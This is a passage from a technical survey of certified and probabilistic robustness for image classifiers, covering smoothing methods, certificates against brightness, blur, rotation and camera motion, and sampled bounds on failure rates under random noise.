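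Using these joint probabilities preserves the full guarantee and requires no extra runs of the network. The shortcut is safe only in special cases, for example if the kept region is convex, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The error also occurs in released software. Khilji and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that discards copies on which its confidence is 0.9 or less. The shortcut gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5, while the correct calculation gave 32.0%. They searched 128 selected images and confirmed that the label changed inside the reported radius for 12 of them. The valid figure without the filter was 39.2%, so filtering lowered the provable accuracy. For another type of filter, they proved a tighter bound that certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 using the joint probabilities. Smoothing without a filter certified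 more, at 948.

### Voting with several networks

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines the outputs of five networks instead of using one. Each network trains on a different level of noise and on the class probabilities of a teacher network. One version gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. The combined network is another base classifier, so the 2019 theorem applies and its guarantee still holds.

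On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the weighted version certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 37% for a single network and 46% for SWEEN, an earlier ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet with the same σ, it certified 24% at radius 0.3, compared with 13% for a single network and 14% for SWEEN. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from using several networks, while the new training matters more on the harder dataset. A version without the varied noise levels did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certifying 51% of images at radius 0.5.

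The reported result of 5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 is probably a mistake. Certifying a radius of four times σ would take more than 200,000 samples, and all the other entries at that multiple are zero.

CEAR makes smoothing slower because every noisy copy has to pass through five networks. It also adds more noise during use, which is meant to hide the gradient from attackers. Defences that hide the gradient have a poor record, but CEAR's certificate does not depend on hiding it.

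### Gaussian noise as a tool of proof

Smoothing uses random noise to prove resistance to small changes that an attacker chooses, not to noise from a camera. In the panda example, sampling also shows directly, with 99.9% confidence, that the base classifier correctly labels at least 89.7% of copies with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. This probabilistic guarantee applies only to that image and that noise, not to fog or blur.

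The certified radius covers a natural change only if the change is very small in ℓ2 size. At ImageNet resolution, even an invisible brightening by one step out of 255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.64. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of one step is typically just as large. A smoothed classifier would very probably withstand such faint sensor noise, because its base classifier has trained on noise more than 100 times as strong, but the certificate does not prove it. There is less reason for confidence about fog, since training on Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on foggy images in Ford and colleagues' tests. Certifying a network against brightening or rotation requires randomly varying the brightness or the angle itself.

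## Certificates against brightness, blur, rotation and other natural changes

Brightening a photograph slightly is a large change when measured by pixel values. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture rise by 0.1, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Researchers commonly certify such pictures at radii of 0.14 to 0.42, so this change is at least 13 times larger than those certificates cover.

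Certifying a much larger radius is not a realistic answer. A change of size 5.54 could also move every value in a 6-by-6 patch of the picture by half the full range. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball big enough to contain natural changes contains so many other images that the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

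A brightness change has only one parameter, the size of the shift, so a certificate can cover a range of shifts instead of a ball of pixel changes. A rotation also has one parameter, its angle, while a camera's position and orientation together have six.

### Random brightness instead of random pixels

*TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) applies randomized smoothing to such parameters. The method is simplest when two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind, as when brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 equals brightening by 0.3. To certify brightness, the algorithm makes many copies of the image, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the network on them, and takes a majority vote.

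If an attacker or a change in daylight has already brightened the image by b, the random shifts centre on b instead of zero. The argument for pixel noise then applies along a single line. In the worst case, the network answers "panda" up to some brightness and something else beyond it, and the vote is safe for every shift smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.3 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.3 × 1.28, or about 0.38, so the certificate covers every uniform shift from −0.38 to +0.38. On a CIFAR-10 image, the largest of these shifts has an ℓ2 norm of about 21.

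Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-curve weights, also combines neatly. A blur 3 pixels wide followed by one 4 pixels wide equals a blur 5 pixels wide, so the squared widths add. Since a blur cannot have a negative width, TSS draws the squared width from an exponential distribution, and the radius becomes

mean × ln(1 / (2 × (1 − pA))).

With a mean of 10 and pA = 0.9, this gives 16, which covers blurs up to 4 pixels wide.

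The brightness proof assumes that pixel values can go above 1 or below 0, but image files keep them between 0 and 1. If a pixel at 0.9 rises by 0.3, the file stores 1.0, and lowering it by 0.3 then gives 0.7, not 0.9. Two shifts in a row don't always have the same effect as one shift by their sum, so the guarantee does not strictly cover overexposed or very dark images.

Standard networks are very sensitive to these changes. An attacker who only tries random brightness shifts within ±40% lowers the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 74.4% to 21.8% according to the paper's text, or 19.6% according to its results table. The table below uses a stronger attack. All figures come from 500 test images:

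| Change | Standard network, attacked | TSS network, clean | TSS network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness within ±40% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur up to 6 pixels wide | 8.2% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Rotation within ±30° | 37.0% | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling within ±30% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

The brightness result is much better than certificates for pixel changes, because the network only has to recognise lighter and darker pictures rather than noisy ones. Certified accuracy is 32.8% when blur, shifts, brightness and contrast may all change at once, over smaller ranges.

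### Rotation and interpolation error

Rotation and scaling need a different method. After a rotation, most pixels of the new image fall between pixels of the old one, and software fills them in by averaging the nearest values. Rotating by 15° twice averages twice, so the result is slightly blurrier than a single rotation by 30°. Random angles alone are therefore not enough for the proof, which requires two rotations to combine exactly into one.

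TSS uses ordinary pixel noise here:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. Certify each rotated copy with Gaussian noise, and note the smallest ℓ2 radius.
3. Bound the ℓ2 distance from every in-between rotation to the nearest rotated copy.
4. If this distance is below the smallest radius, and all the copies get the same label, every angle in the range is safe.

The third step has to cover infinitely many angles. The algorithm measures the squared distance at many intermediate angles, then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change per degree. Suppose the squared distance is 0.04 at one angle and 0.05 at another 0.001° away, and can change by at most 20 per degree. Between those angles it cannot exceed 0.045 + 20 × 0.0005 = 0.055, so the distance stays below 0.24, and a radius of 0.64 would more than cover it.

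The intermediate angles add little computation because the algorithm never runs the network on them. For CIFAR-10, it used 556 rotated copies with about 200 finer steps between neighboring copies, and computed the distance bound in under two seconds. Running the network takes far longer. Certifying an ImageNet image took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds, even though the algorithm stops as soon as any copy fails.

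This certificate also reduces accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects through heavy pixel noise. The network's clean accuracy falls to 46.2% for rotation. Under the scaling attack, the TSS network scored 36.4% despite its guarantee, well below the standard network's 49.8%.

### Changes without a convenient formula

Many natural changes have no simple formula and do not combine in a simple way. For such changes, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate the change. This network encodes the image and the severity separately, adds the two codes, and decodes the sum into a changed image. Adding the codes makes the imitated change behave partly like a brightness shift, whose severities add when shifts are combined. Extra random noise inside the network covers the remaining difference.

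The radius is Φ⁻¹(pA) / M, where M grows with that difference:

M = √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

σ₁ is the noise on the severity, σ₂ is the noise inside the stand-in, and d measures how far the change is from being additive. If d is zero, the formula reduces to σ₁Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1, d = 0.15 and pA = 0.9, M is 2.5 and the radius is 0.51, compared with 0.64 when d is zero.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth gave what Hao and colleagues present as the first certificates for several kinds of blur:

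| Change | Standard network, attacked | GSmooth, attacked | GSmooth, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 3.4% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 49.2% | 45.3% |
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

The certified figures are close to those measured under attack, so the proofs understate robustness only slightly. But the proofs apply directly to the stand-in, and they cover the real blur only after a correction for the stand-in's error. Hao and colleagues prove that if this error is always below ε, the corrected radius is at least 1 − Aε times the original, where A is a constant. The error must stay below ε for every image and severity that the certificate covers, so a small average error is not enough. The paper illustrates its idea with a car in snow, but it certifies only blurs, pixelation and simple geometric or lighting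 changes.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns the set of changes from examples, by training a generative model on CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions from a standard benchmark. The model turns a clean image and a short code into a corrupted image, and the perturbation set consists of every image it can produce from codes up to a chosen size. A network trained on images from the worst codes reached 66% accuracy under attack within this set, compared with 17.8% for one trained on the corrupted images directly. These accuracies are not certified, though the paper also uses the set for randomized smoothing. The model reproduced the corruptions with an average error of 0.005, but this average doesn't show how far those it reproduced worst lie outside the set.

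*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) introduces GCert, which extends certification to changes in weather and artistic style. A generative model maps points in a latent space to images. GCert searches for directions in this space that each gradually change one property, such as the amount of rain, without affecting the others. The versions of an image from dry to rainy then correspond to a straight line segment in the latent space.

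A segment is convenient to verify because a ReLU network maps it to a chain of straight pieces. A verifier can follow each piece exactly and calculate what share of the segment keeps the right label. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the computation required grows polynomially instead of exponentially. But the segment contains only one series of pictures, with the rain that the generative model produces. Real rain could differ, for example by putting a drop over the one part of a road sign that the network relies on.

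### Verifying haze and blur without sampling

Some changes have so few settings that software can try them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) did this for blur. Its blur averages square blocks of pixels whose width is a whole number, so each image has only finitely many blurred versions. If the network labels all of them correctly, this proves that it is robust to this type of blur on that image.

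Other changes are continuous but follow a straight line. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze as

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.

As ε grows, every pixel moves linearly towards the haze colour. In the earlier fog example, where ε reaches 0.5, two pixels move together from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.7. Interval bounds would also include the combination 0.5 and 0.6, which the haze cannot produce. Linear bounds exclude this combination because they express both pixels in terms of ε. The formula is exact for uniform haze, but outdoor fog is thicker over distant objects.

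*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) certifies all weighted averages of a set of example images. With suitable examples, this covers changes in brightness, contrast and weather, as well as motion blur and dust on the lens. It does not cover movement, because averaging a picture of a car on the left with one of a car on the right gives two faint cars, not one in the middle. Snow seems to have the same problem, because averaging a clear image with a snowy one makes the flakes fainter but never moves them.

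The most realistic test so far concerns a wildfire detector for aircraft. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes this work by the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems. From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel of the infrared camera, and the optics spread its light over 5 by 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors of the same model. The manufacturer supplied a formula for the spread and checked it in the laboratory.

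The formula was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a small network to copy it and joined the copy to the detector. The combined network has four inputs: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within its pixel, the blur and the intensity. The researchers gave α,β-CROWN four hours per background image to prove that the detector would report the fire for every allowed combination of these inputs.

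The results table lists 2,011 such tasks, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698. The verifier proved 548, found counterexamples for 212, and ran out of time on 1,251. A proof took more than two hours on average, even though this detector has only about 92,000 weights. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases of a simpler property with one input, which required that making a fire up to twice as intense never lowers the detector's score. In 44% of these cases, it found an intensity at which the score fell.

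Even if the certificates are incomplete, a counterexample of this kind helps engineers by identifying a background on which the detector needs more training. The proofs have a small gap because nobody has yet verified that the copy's error stays below the sensor's own noise for all inputs, although it did on training and validation data. The researchers also used artificial fire signals, which they added to real flight recordings.

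### A camera that moves

Durand and colleagues certify networks against changes in the camera's position and angle. They can do this exactly for a flat surface, such as a road sign, because a formula gives the position of each of its points in the image after the camera moves. The formula also holds for scenes of any shape if the camera only turns about its optical centre. It fails if the camera also moves sideways past objects at different distances, because near objects shift more than far ones.

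Even with an exact formula, a pixel's value changes irregularly. As a camera turns past a sign, a pixel may go from black to white to grey. The method samples this curve, fits straight lines above and below it, and uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the curve might extend beyond these lines between samples. It then moves the lines outwards by that amount and passes them to a verifier.

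Few networks passed certification. For a classifier of MNIST digits, the method certified 76% of images against sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% against up to 5°, and none at 10°. For traffic signs, it certified no images against any of the six kinds of movement tested. A runway-visibility classifier for pilots provably kept its label on 16% of images when the camera could shift by 10 cm, and on 1% when it could rotate by 1°.

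Durand and colleagues treat these results as evidence of vulnerability, which may be partly right because the runway classifier was not trained for robustness. But the straight lines also enclose some images that no camera movement produces, so a failed proof does not show that a real movement changes the label. The image border causes another difficulty, because a turning camera brings into view scenery that the original photograph does not contain. The experiments filled this gap with black. Filling it with a mirrored copy of the image instead raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 7% to 9% for turns of up to 5°.

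### Cameras combined with laser sensors

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that use both. Its method resembles the one TSS uses for rotation. It can add a different amount of noise to each sensor's data, although the experiments used the same noise level for both. It also takes the median of the detector's results instead of a vote, because a detector outputs a confidence and a box around the object, not just a label.

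No formula describes how a scene looks to both sensors when the car ahead turns, so the researchers generated every view in a driving simulator. They turned the car by up to 30° either way in steps of 0.1°, and separately varied its distance from 10 to 15 metres. The table shows the share of 62 scenes in which each system provably detects the car with at least 80% confidence, and then the share in which its box provably overlaps the true one by more than half:

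| Detector | Sensors | Car turns: detected / located | Distance varies: detected / located |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% / 0% | 27.4% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% / 53.2% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

A second sensor can help, as CLOCs shows, but much depends on how the system combines the two. FocalsConv was guaranteed to detect the turning car but not to locate it, and when the distance varied, it was not guaranteed to detect the car either. The proofs also rest on an assumption about the simulator, that the largest change within each tiny step occurs at the end. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it.

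### Directions learned from similar images

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) certifies against variation found in similar images, without specifying a transformation. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar images in a dataset and calculates the directions in which they vary most. It then adds more noise in those directions and none in directions where the similar images do not differ. On photographs of faces, this noise opens a mouth or alters skin tone, whereas ordinary noise would add static. The certified set is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where the similar images vary more.

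For a network that detects smiles, the method certified 92% of 100 test images at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the same σ adds much less total noise in that method and because the network was not trained with noise. Ordinary smoothing usually fails without such training.

The certificate also covers less than the word "semantic" suggests. The ellipsoid extends in only about 500 directions, so a new photograph of the same face with slight sensor noise almost certainly lies outside it. The proof also keeps the original image's neighbours when the image changes, but a deployed system would receive only the changed image and look up different neighbours, which would change the noise and therefore the classifier. Niazi and colleagues add that the method suits aligned pictures such as cropped faces better than ordinary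 photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

### Whether real changes lie inside the certified set

The proofs are most convincing where physics or engineering determines the change. Examples include a turning camera, a flat sign, a blur that the manufacturer has measured, and software settings that an engineer can list completely. The uncertainty is then mostly about the permitted range, such as how far a camera mount can bend, which engineers can measure.

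A real image rarely matches the formula exactly. Saving a 224 by 224 pixel image in an 8-bit file rounds every value, which typically moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44. Some TSS certificates allow for extra pixel changes on top of a rotation and a brightness shift, but the experiments use an allowance of only 0.05. Rounding will hardly ever change the label in practice, but the brightness certificate does not prove that it won't.

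Snow and glare are harder to certify because nobody has an exact formula for them. Glare drives pixels to the sensor's maximum, where the brightness formula no longer holds. Snowflakes can be arranged in countless ways, and a single "severity" number describes only one family of arrangements. A researcher could photograph a scene with and without snow and measure how far the snowy picture lies from the certified set, but finding a small distance in a hundred scenes would only be statistical evidence about those conditions and wouldn't prove the same for the next snowfall.

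A certificate might still be a sign of wider robustness. Li and colleagues tested this by running networks certified against combined blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast on the standard corruption benchmarks at the highest severity. These benchmarks include snow, frost and fog, which the certificates do not cover. On CIFAR-10-C, the certified network scored 67.4%, compared with 65.6% for AugMix and 53.9% for a standard network. On ImageNet-C, the certified network scored 21.9%, better than the standard network's 18.3% but worse than the 25.7% of AugMix, whose certified accuracy was zero.

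## Guarantees on failure rates and average accuracy under natural noise

Most of the certificates described so far fail if any allowed change would switch the label, however unlikely that change is. This standard is right for attacks, because an attacker will search for such a change and use it. Sensor noise, however, occurs by chance. Under this standard, a network would be denied a certificate because of a harmful noise pattern that occurs once in a billion frames, or about once a year for a camera filming continuously at 30 frames a second.

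The small two-input network from the explanation of interval bounds illustrates the difference. Its inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, and its label is "panda" as long as the output is above 0.5. If each input can move by up to 0.16, a worst-case verifier finds a counterexample and cannot certify the label. Suppose instead that each input moves at random, with every value in that range equally likely. The output then falls to 0.5 or below only if the second input lands in the lowest 0.01 of its 0.32-wide range, which happens 3.1% of the time. The label stays "panda" the other 96.9% of the time. An engineer can compare the 3.1% failure rate with the error rate that a product can tolerate, but the counterexample alone does not allow that comparison.

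Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *PROVEN* that simple random perturbations of moderate size could make some MNIST and CIFAR networks misclassify up to 100% of the images.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

The probabilistic robustness of a network f at an image x with correct label y is

P[f(x + δ) = y], where δ is a random change from a stated distribution.

The failure rate p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the wrong label. The chance that n independent noisy copies all get the correct label is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 copies, this chance is just under 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 independent draws can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this limit is 3 divided by the number of draws. A guarantee is still possible with a few failures, but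 the limit is higher. For three failures in 3,000 draws, it is about 0.26%.

A failure rate of 0.1% is less reassuring for video. At 30 frames a second, it means about 1.8 wrong labels a minute if the frames are independent, which real frames are not. Electronic noise changes with every frame, so software could often correct an isolated wrong label by comparing it with the labels of neighbouring frames. Dirt on the lens or a low sun affects many frames in a row, and the same 0.1% could then be a single failure lasting 86 seconds each day. The sampled limit also applies to only one image, while a moving camera keeps recording new ones.

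Plain sampling needs many draws when failures have to be very rare. A limit of one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. Webb and colleagues instead split the rare event into several more common ones. They first estimate how often noise reduces the correct label's lead to some moderate level. Starting from those noisy copies, they then estimate how often the lead shrinks further, and so on until the label switches. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure rate is one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest sample. The result is an estimate without a formal guarantee.

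Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, provide a guarantee that also covers the size of the lead. Their method draws N noisy copies and records the smallest lead that the correct label has over a chosen rival. If

N ≥ (2/p) × (ln(1/q) + 1),

a new noisy copy will have at least this lead with probability 1 − p. The guarantee itself is false with probability at most q. For a failure rate of 0.1% and a q of one in 100,000, N is about 25,000. The direct calculation above needs only about 11,500 draws for the same failure rate and confidence, so the theorem asks for about twice as many samples as necessary.

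### Calculating the probability

PROVEN avoids sampling by calculating a limit on the failure rate from the network's weights. The earlier linear example, in which "panda" leads "gibbon" by 0.5 and each of the 3,072 input values has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, is a good way to see how. In the worst case, a change of 0.016 per value is enough to close the lead, but independent random changes mostly cancel. For noise that is symmetric and never changes a value by more than ε, Weng and colleagues use the bound

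failure probability ≤ exp(−lead² / (2 × ε² × w²)),

where w is the ℓ2 size of the list of weights, here 0.55. This bound stays below 0.01% until ε reaches 0.21, about 13 times the worst-case limit.

The gain on real networks is much smaller because they are not linear. PROVEN encloses the lead between two linear functions, as worst-case verifiers do, and then applies the probability bound to the lower one. The two functions must bound the lead for every input in the range, so they become looser as the range grows. At a failure rate of at most 0.01%, PROVEN certified ranges about 1.8 and 3.5 times as large as those of two worst-case methods. The probability bound requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel or follows a Gaussian distribution, which rules out fog and most blur.

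Anderson and Sojoudi compared their sampling method with PROVEN on MNIST networks, using uniform noise. They searched for the largest range in which the failure rate stayed below a chosen limit, and averaged the results over ten images. For networks with ReLU units, sampling certified ranges about 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN did. The advantage was greatest for the larger and deeper networks, and shrank for linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear functions are exact. This supports the explanation that the worst-case step causes most of the loss. Sampling has a small chance of giving a false guarantee, and testing one range after another increases that chance. With a q of one in 100,000 per test, a search over 20 ranges would have at most a 0.02% chance of a false guarantee.

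Branch-and-bound can tighten the calculation. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits undecided ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases, bounds the probability of a correct label in each case, and adds up the bounds. In the two-input network above, the "off" case has a probability of 7.0% and is always safe. The "on" case contributes 89.8%, which gives the total of 96.9%. The method is complete for ReLU networks, so with enough time it can always decide whether the failure rate is below a given limit.

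BaB-prob was tested on whether it could determine, within two minutes, if a CIFAR-10 or MNIST image would keep its label under at least 95% of small Gaussian changes. Its success depended heavily on the network. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten fully connected layers of 1,024 units, the better version of BaB-prob settled every case and PROVEN settled half. For a convolutional network with four layers of 32 channels, the figures were 33% and 3%.

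Wang and Tsiotras class the method as analytic, but their experiments used sampling to estimate the probability of each case because the exact calculation was slow in so many dimensions. The results therefore hold with a stated confidence, usually above 99.99%. Plain sampling can reach that confidence for a 95% requirement with 180 draws, if none fails. At such a loose limit, the more complicated method has no obvious practical benefit unless the true failure rate is close to 5%, in which case plain sampling needs many more draws.

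Other methods combine the two approaches. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find where the safe region ends, then divides the input space into provably safe and provably unsafe pieces. The total probabilities of the safe and unsafe pieces give a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network. The resulting linear bounds are tighter than those from a full proof, but they are sound only with a stated probability.

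### Certifying where the output lies

When a network outputs a position or a speed, a user may want to know where the output will lie under noise, as well as whether it will be safe. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, fit a simple shape, such as an ellipse, around the outputs for a sample of noisy inputs. With enough samples, the shape will probably contain most future outputs. The formula for the required number of samples is the same as in their other theorem, except that the number of values needed to describe the shape replaces the 1 in the brackets.

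In one example, a network turns five inputs into two outputs, and each input varies uniformly by up to 0.1. An ellipse with fixed proportions needs three values, two for its centre and one for its size. The method needs 291 samples to find an ellipse that contains at least 90% of future outputs, with a one in 100,000 chance that this guarantee is false. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network. The whole ellipse lay inside the safe region, which guarantees with the same confidence that the network's output is safe at least 90% of the time.

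A larger shape around a network's sampled outputs can sometimes certify safety when the smallest one cannot. Anderson and Sojoudi built a network whose outputs are always safe and fill the upper half of a diamond. The smallest circle around the sampled outputs extended below the half-diamond into the unsafe region, so it could not certify safety, but a larger circle placed farther from the unsafe region could. Their method therefore lets the user choose how to weigh a tight fit against a safe margin.

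### PRBench

Researchers have studied how to measure probabilistic robustness more than how to improve it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks, seven datasets and ten network designs. The methods included ordinary training, several kinds of adversarial training, training on random noise, and AT-PR, which runs many attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors.

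The benchmark measures how often noise leaves a correct label unchanged, and excludes images that the network already misclassifies. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. Its last two columns multiply these rates by clean accuracy, which gives the share of noisy copies with correct labels if every image that was misclassified to begin with counts as a failure:

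| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct labels kept, noise up to 0.03 | Correct labels kept, noise up to 0.12 | Correct overall, noise up to 0.03 | Correct overall, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
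| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. By their measure, the adversarially trained network does better than the noise-trained networks at both noise levels. It also keeps 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for the network trained on uniform noise.

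But users need correct labels, and the adversarially trained network does less well on overall accuracy. Under light noise, it is about nine points worse than an ordinary network because it misclassifies so many clean images. Under heavy uniform noise, it only matches the network trained on Gaussian noise. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it has a clear advantage, with 76.7% correct overall against 65.8%. Adversarial training therefore makes most sense for a system that will often face heavy noise or attacks. Each pass through the data takes about ten times as long as in training on noise, and about 50 times as long with AT-PR.

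The adversarially trained networks also had a larger gap in the rate of kept labels between training and test images. The rate was 11.4 points higher on training images with standard adversarial training, compared with 6.2 points with ordinary training. Measuring probabilistic robustness on training images would therefore overstate a network's robustness on new images.

All the random noise in the benchmark affects each pixel independently. Results under other natural changes can be far worse. In later tests on tissue images, Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, but its probability of a correct label fell to 62.8% under one direction of brightness change and 76.8% under the other.

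### When the noise distribution is unknown

Every figure above depends on the chosen distribution, and engineers rarely know the true one. For example, a camera's noise may depend on the temperature or how dark the scene is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a set of possible distributions and reporting the lowest robustness under any of them.

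If the set of noise distributions contains only uniform noise, the measure is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution within the allowed size, it includes one that always produces the most harmful change, so the measure becomes the same as adversarial robustness. The set should fall between these extremes and contain all the noise that the sensors could plausibly produce.

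To find the worst distribution, Wang and colleagues train a mixture of Gaussians to cause as many errors as possible. A small network can adjust the mixture to each image. They generate the noise at low resolution and enlarge it to the size of the image, which makes it smoother than independent pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, ResNet-18 kept 97.2% of its correct labels under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise, but 76.3% under the optimised mixture. AutoAttack reduced the figure to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, the figure fell from 95.2% under uniform noise to 53.2% under the mixture.

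The paper calls these estimates conservative, and they are lower than the usual ones. But the optimiser may not find the worst distribution, and the paper's own results suggest that it often doesn't. Image-dependent noise includes image-independent noise as a special case, so the worst image-dependent noise should leave no more labels unchanged. In the experiments, however, image-dependent noise left 84.2% of the labels unchanged, while image-independent noise left only 73.3%. The search for the worst image-dependent noise must therefore have missed the minimum by at least 10.9 percentage points. Like an attack, this method can show that a network is less robust than it seemed, but it cannot guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

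### What sampled guarantees establish

Mu and Lim object that no finite sample can verify that an image's failure rate is below a given tolerance. An engineer can only state the probability that a test is right about the failure rate, which is itself a probability, and they consider this confusing. The engineer must also choose both a tolerance and a confidence level, so results with different choices are hard to compare.

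Sampling can't give certainty, but a confidence level limits how often a network passes the test when it should fail. If the network's true failure rate on an image is just above 0.1%, it will still pass the 3,000-draw test about 5% of the time. Over 1,000 such images, it will therefore pass on about 50 by luck. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces this to about one, and takes about 6,900 draws per image. The remaining risk is known and easy to make small, so I would call the guarantee verifiable in practice.

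Their criticism of small samples is stronger. Robey and colleagues, who developed a training method for probabilistic robustness, estimated failure rates from 100 noisy copies and used the observed rate directly. A network with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of failing on at most one of 100 copies, and so of appearing to meet a 1% limit.

Mu and Lim also recommend an exact calculation over the Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation that they expect to be unreliable for rates near zero. Their example does not show this, because the two methods agree. With two failures in 30 draws, the exact test does not support a failure rate of at most 1%. The approximate interval starts at 1.5%, which they treat as support for that claim, but an interval entirely above 1% is evidence against it. With no failures in 30 draws, the upper limit is 9.9% with the approximation and 9.5% with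 the exact calculation, so the approximation is slightly too cautious in this case. Since the exact calculation is easy, there is little reason to use anything else.

### From one image to a population

Mu and Lim's measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the network labels an image correctly when both the image and the change to it are random. It doesn't require a tolerance for each image, and it can be estimated in the same way as ordinary test accuracy, with just one noisy copy of each test image. It can also be more informative than the share of images that meet a tolerance. If every image has a failure rate of 9%, all of them meet a tolerance of 10%, but a user gets the right label only 91% of the time. However, because tower robustness is an average, it can be high even if the network always fails on a particular image.

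Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "panda or gibbon", that contains the correct label with a chosen probability. *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives such a guarantee over random images and random noise together. To reach 90% under noise, the method can aim to include the correct label for about 94.7% of the noisy copies of 95% of the images, since 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. It uses noisy copies of a separate set of labelled images to find the threshold for including a label. A worst-case version has to include the correct label under every allowed change, and in the experiments on CIFAR-100 it returned larger sets, which are less useful to a person choosing between the labels.

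Both guarantees require someone to know the distribution of the noise. Kumar and colleagues need only a limit on its average size.

### The Wasserstein certificate

The method starts by adding random noise to every input before classifying it. Unlike randomized smoothing, it uses a single noisy copy and takes no vote. The proof then compares the model's accuracy on the original population of images with its accuracy after a shift:

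1. Take an image and its changed version, at distance d from each other. Each produces a cloud of possible noisy copies. The probability of a correct label can differ between the two images only to the extent that the clouds do not overlap. Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on this difference.
2. Pair every image in the original population with one in the shifted population that has the same label. The Wasserstein distance between the populations is the smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve. Suppose that it is at most ε.
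3. The loss of accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over all the pairs.
4. The function ψ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as d grows. The average of ψ(d) is therefore at most ψ of the average distance, and so at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε / (2σ)) − 1.

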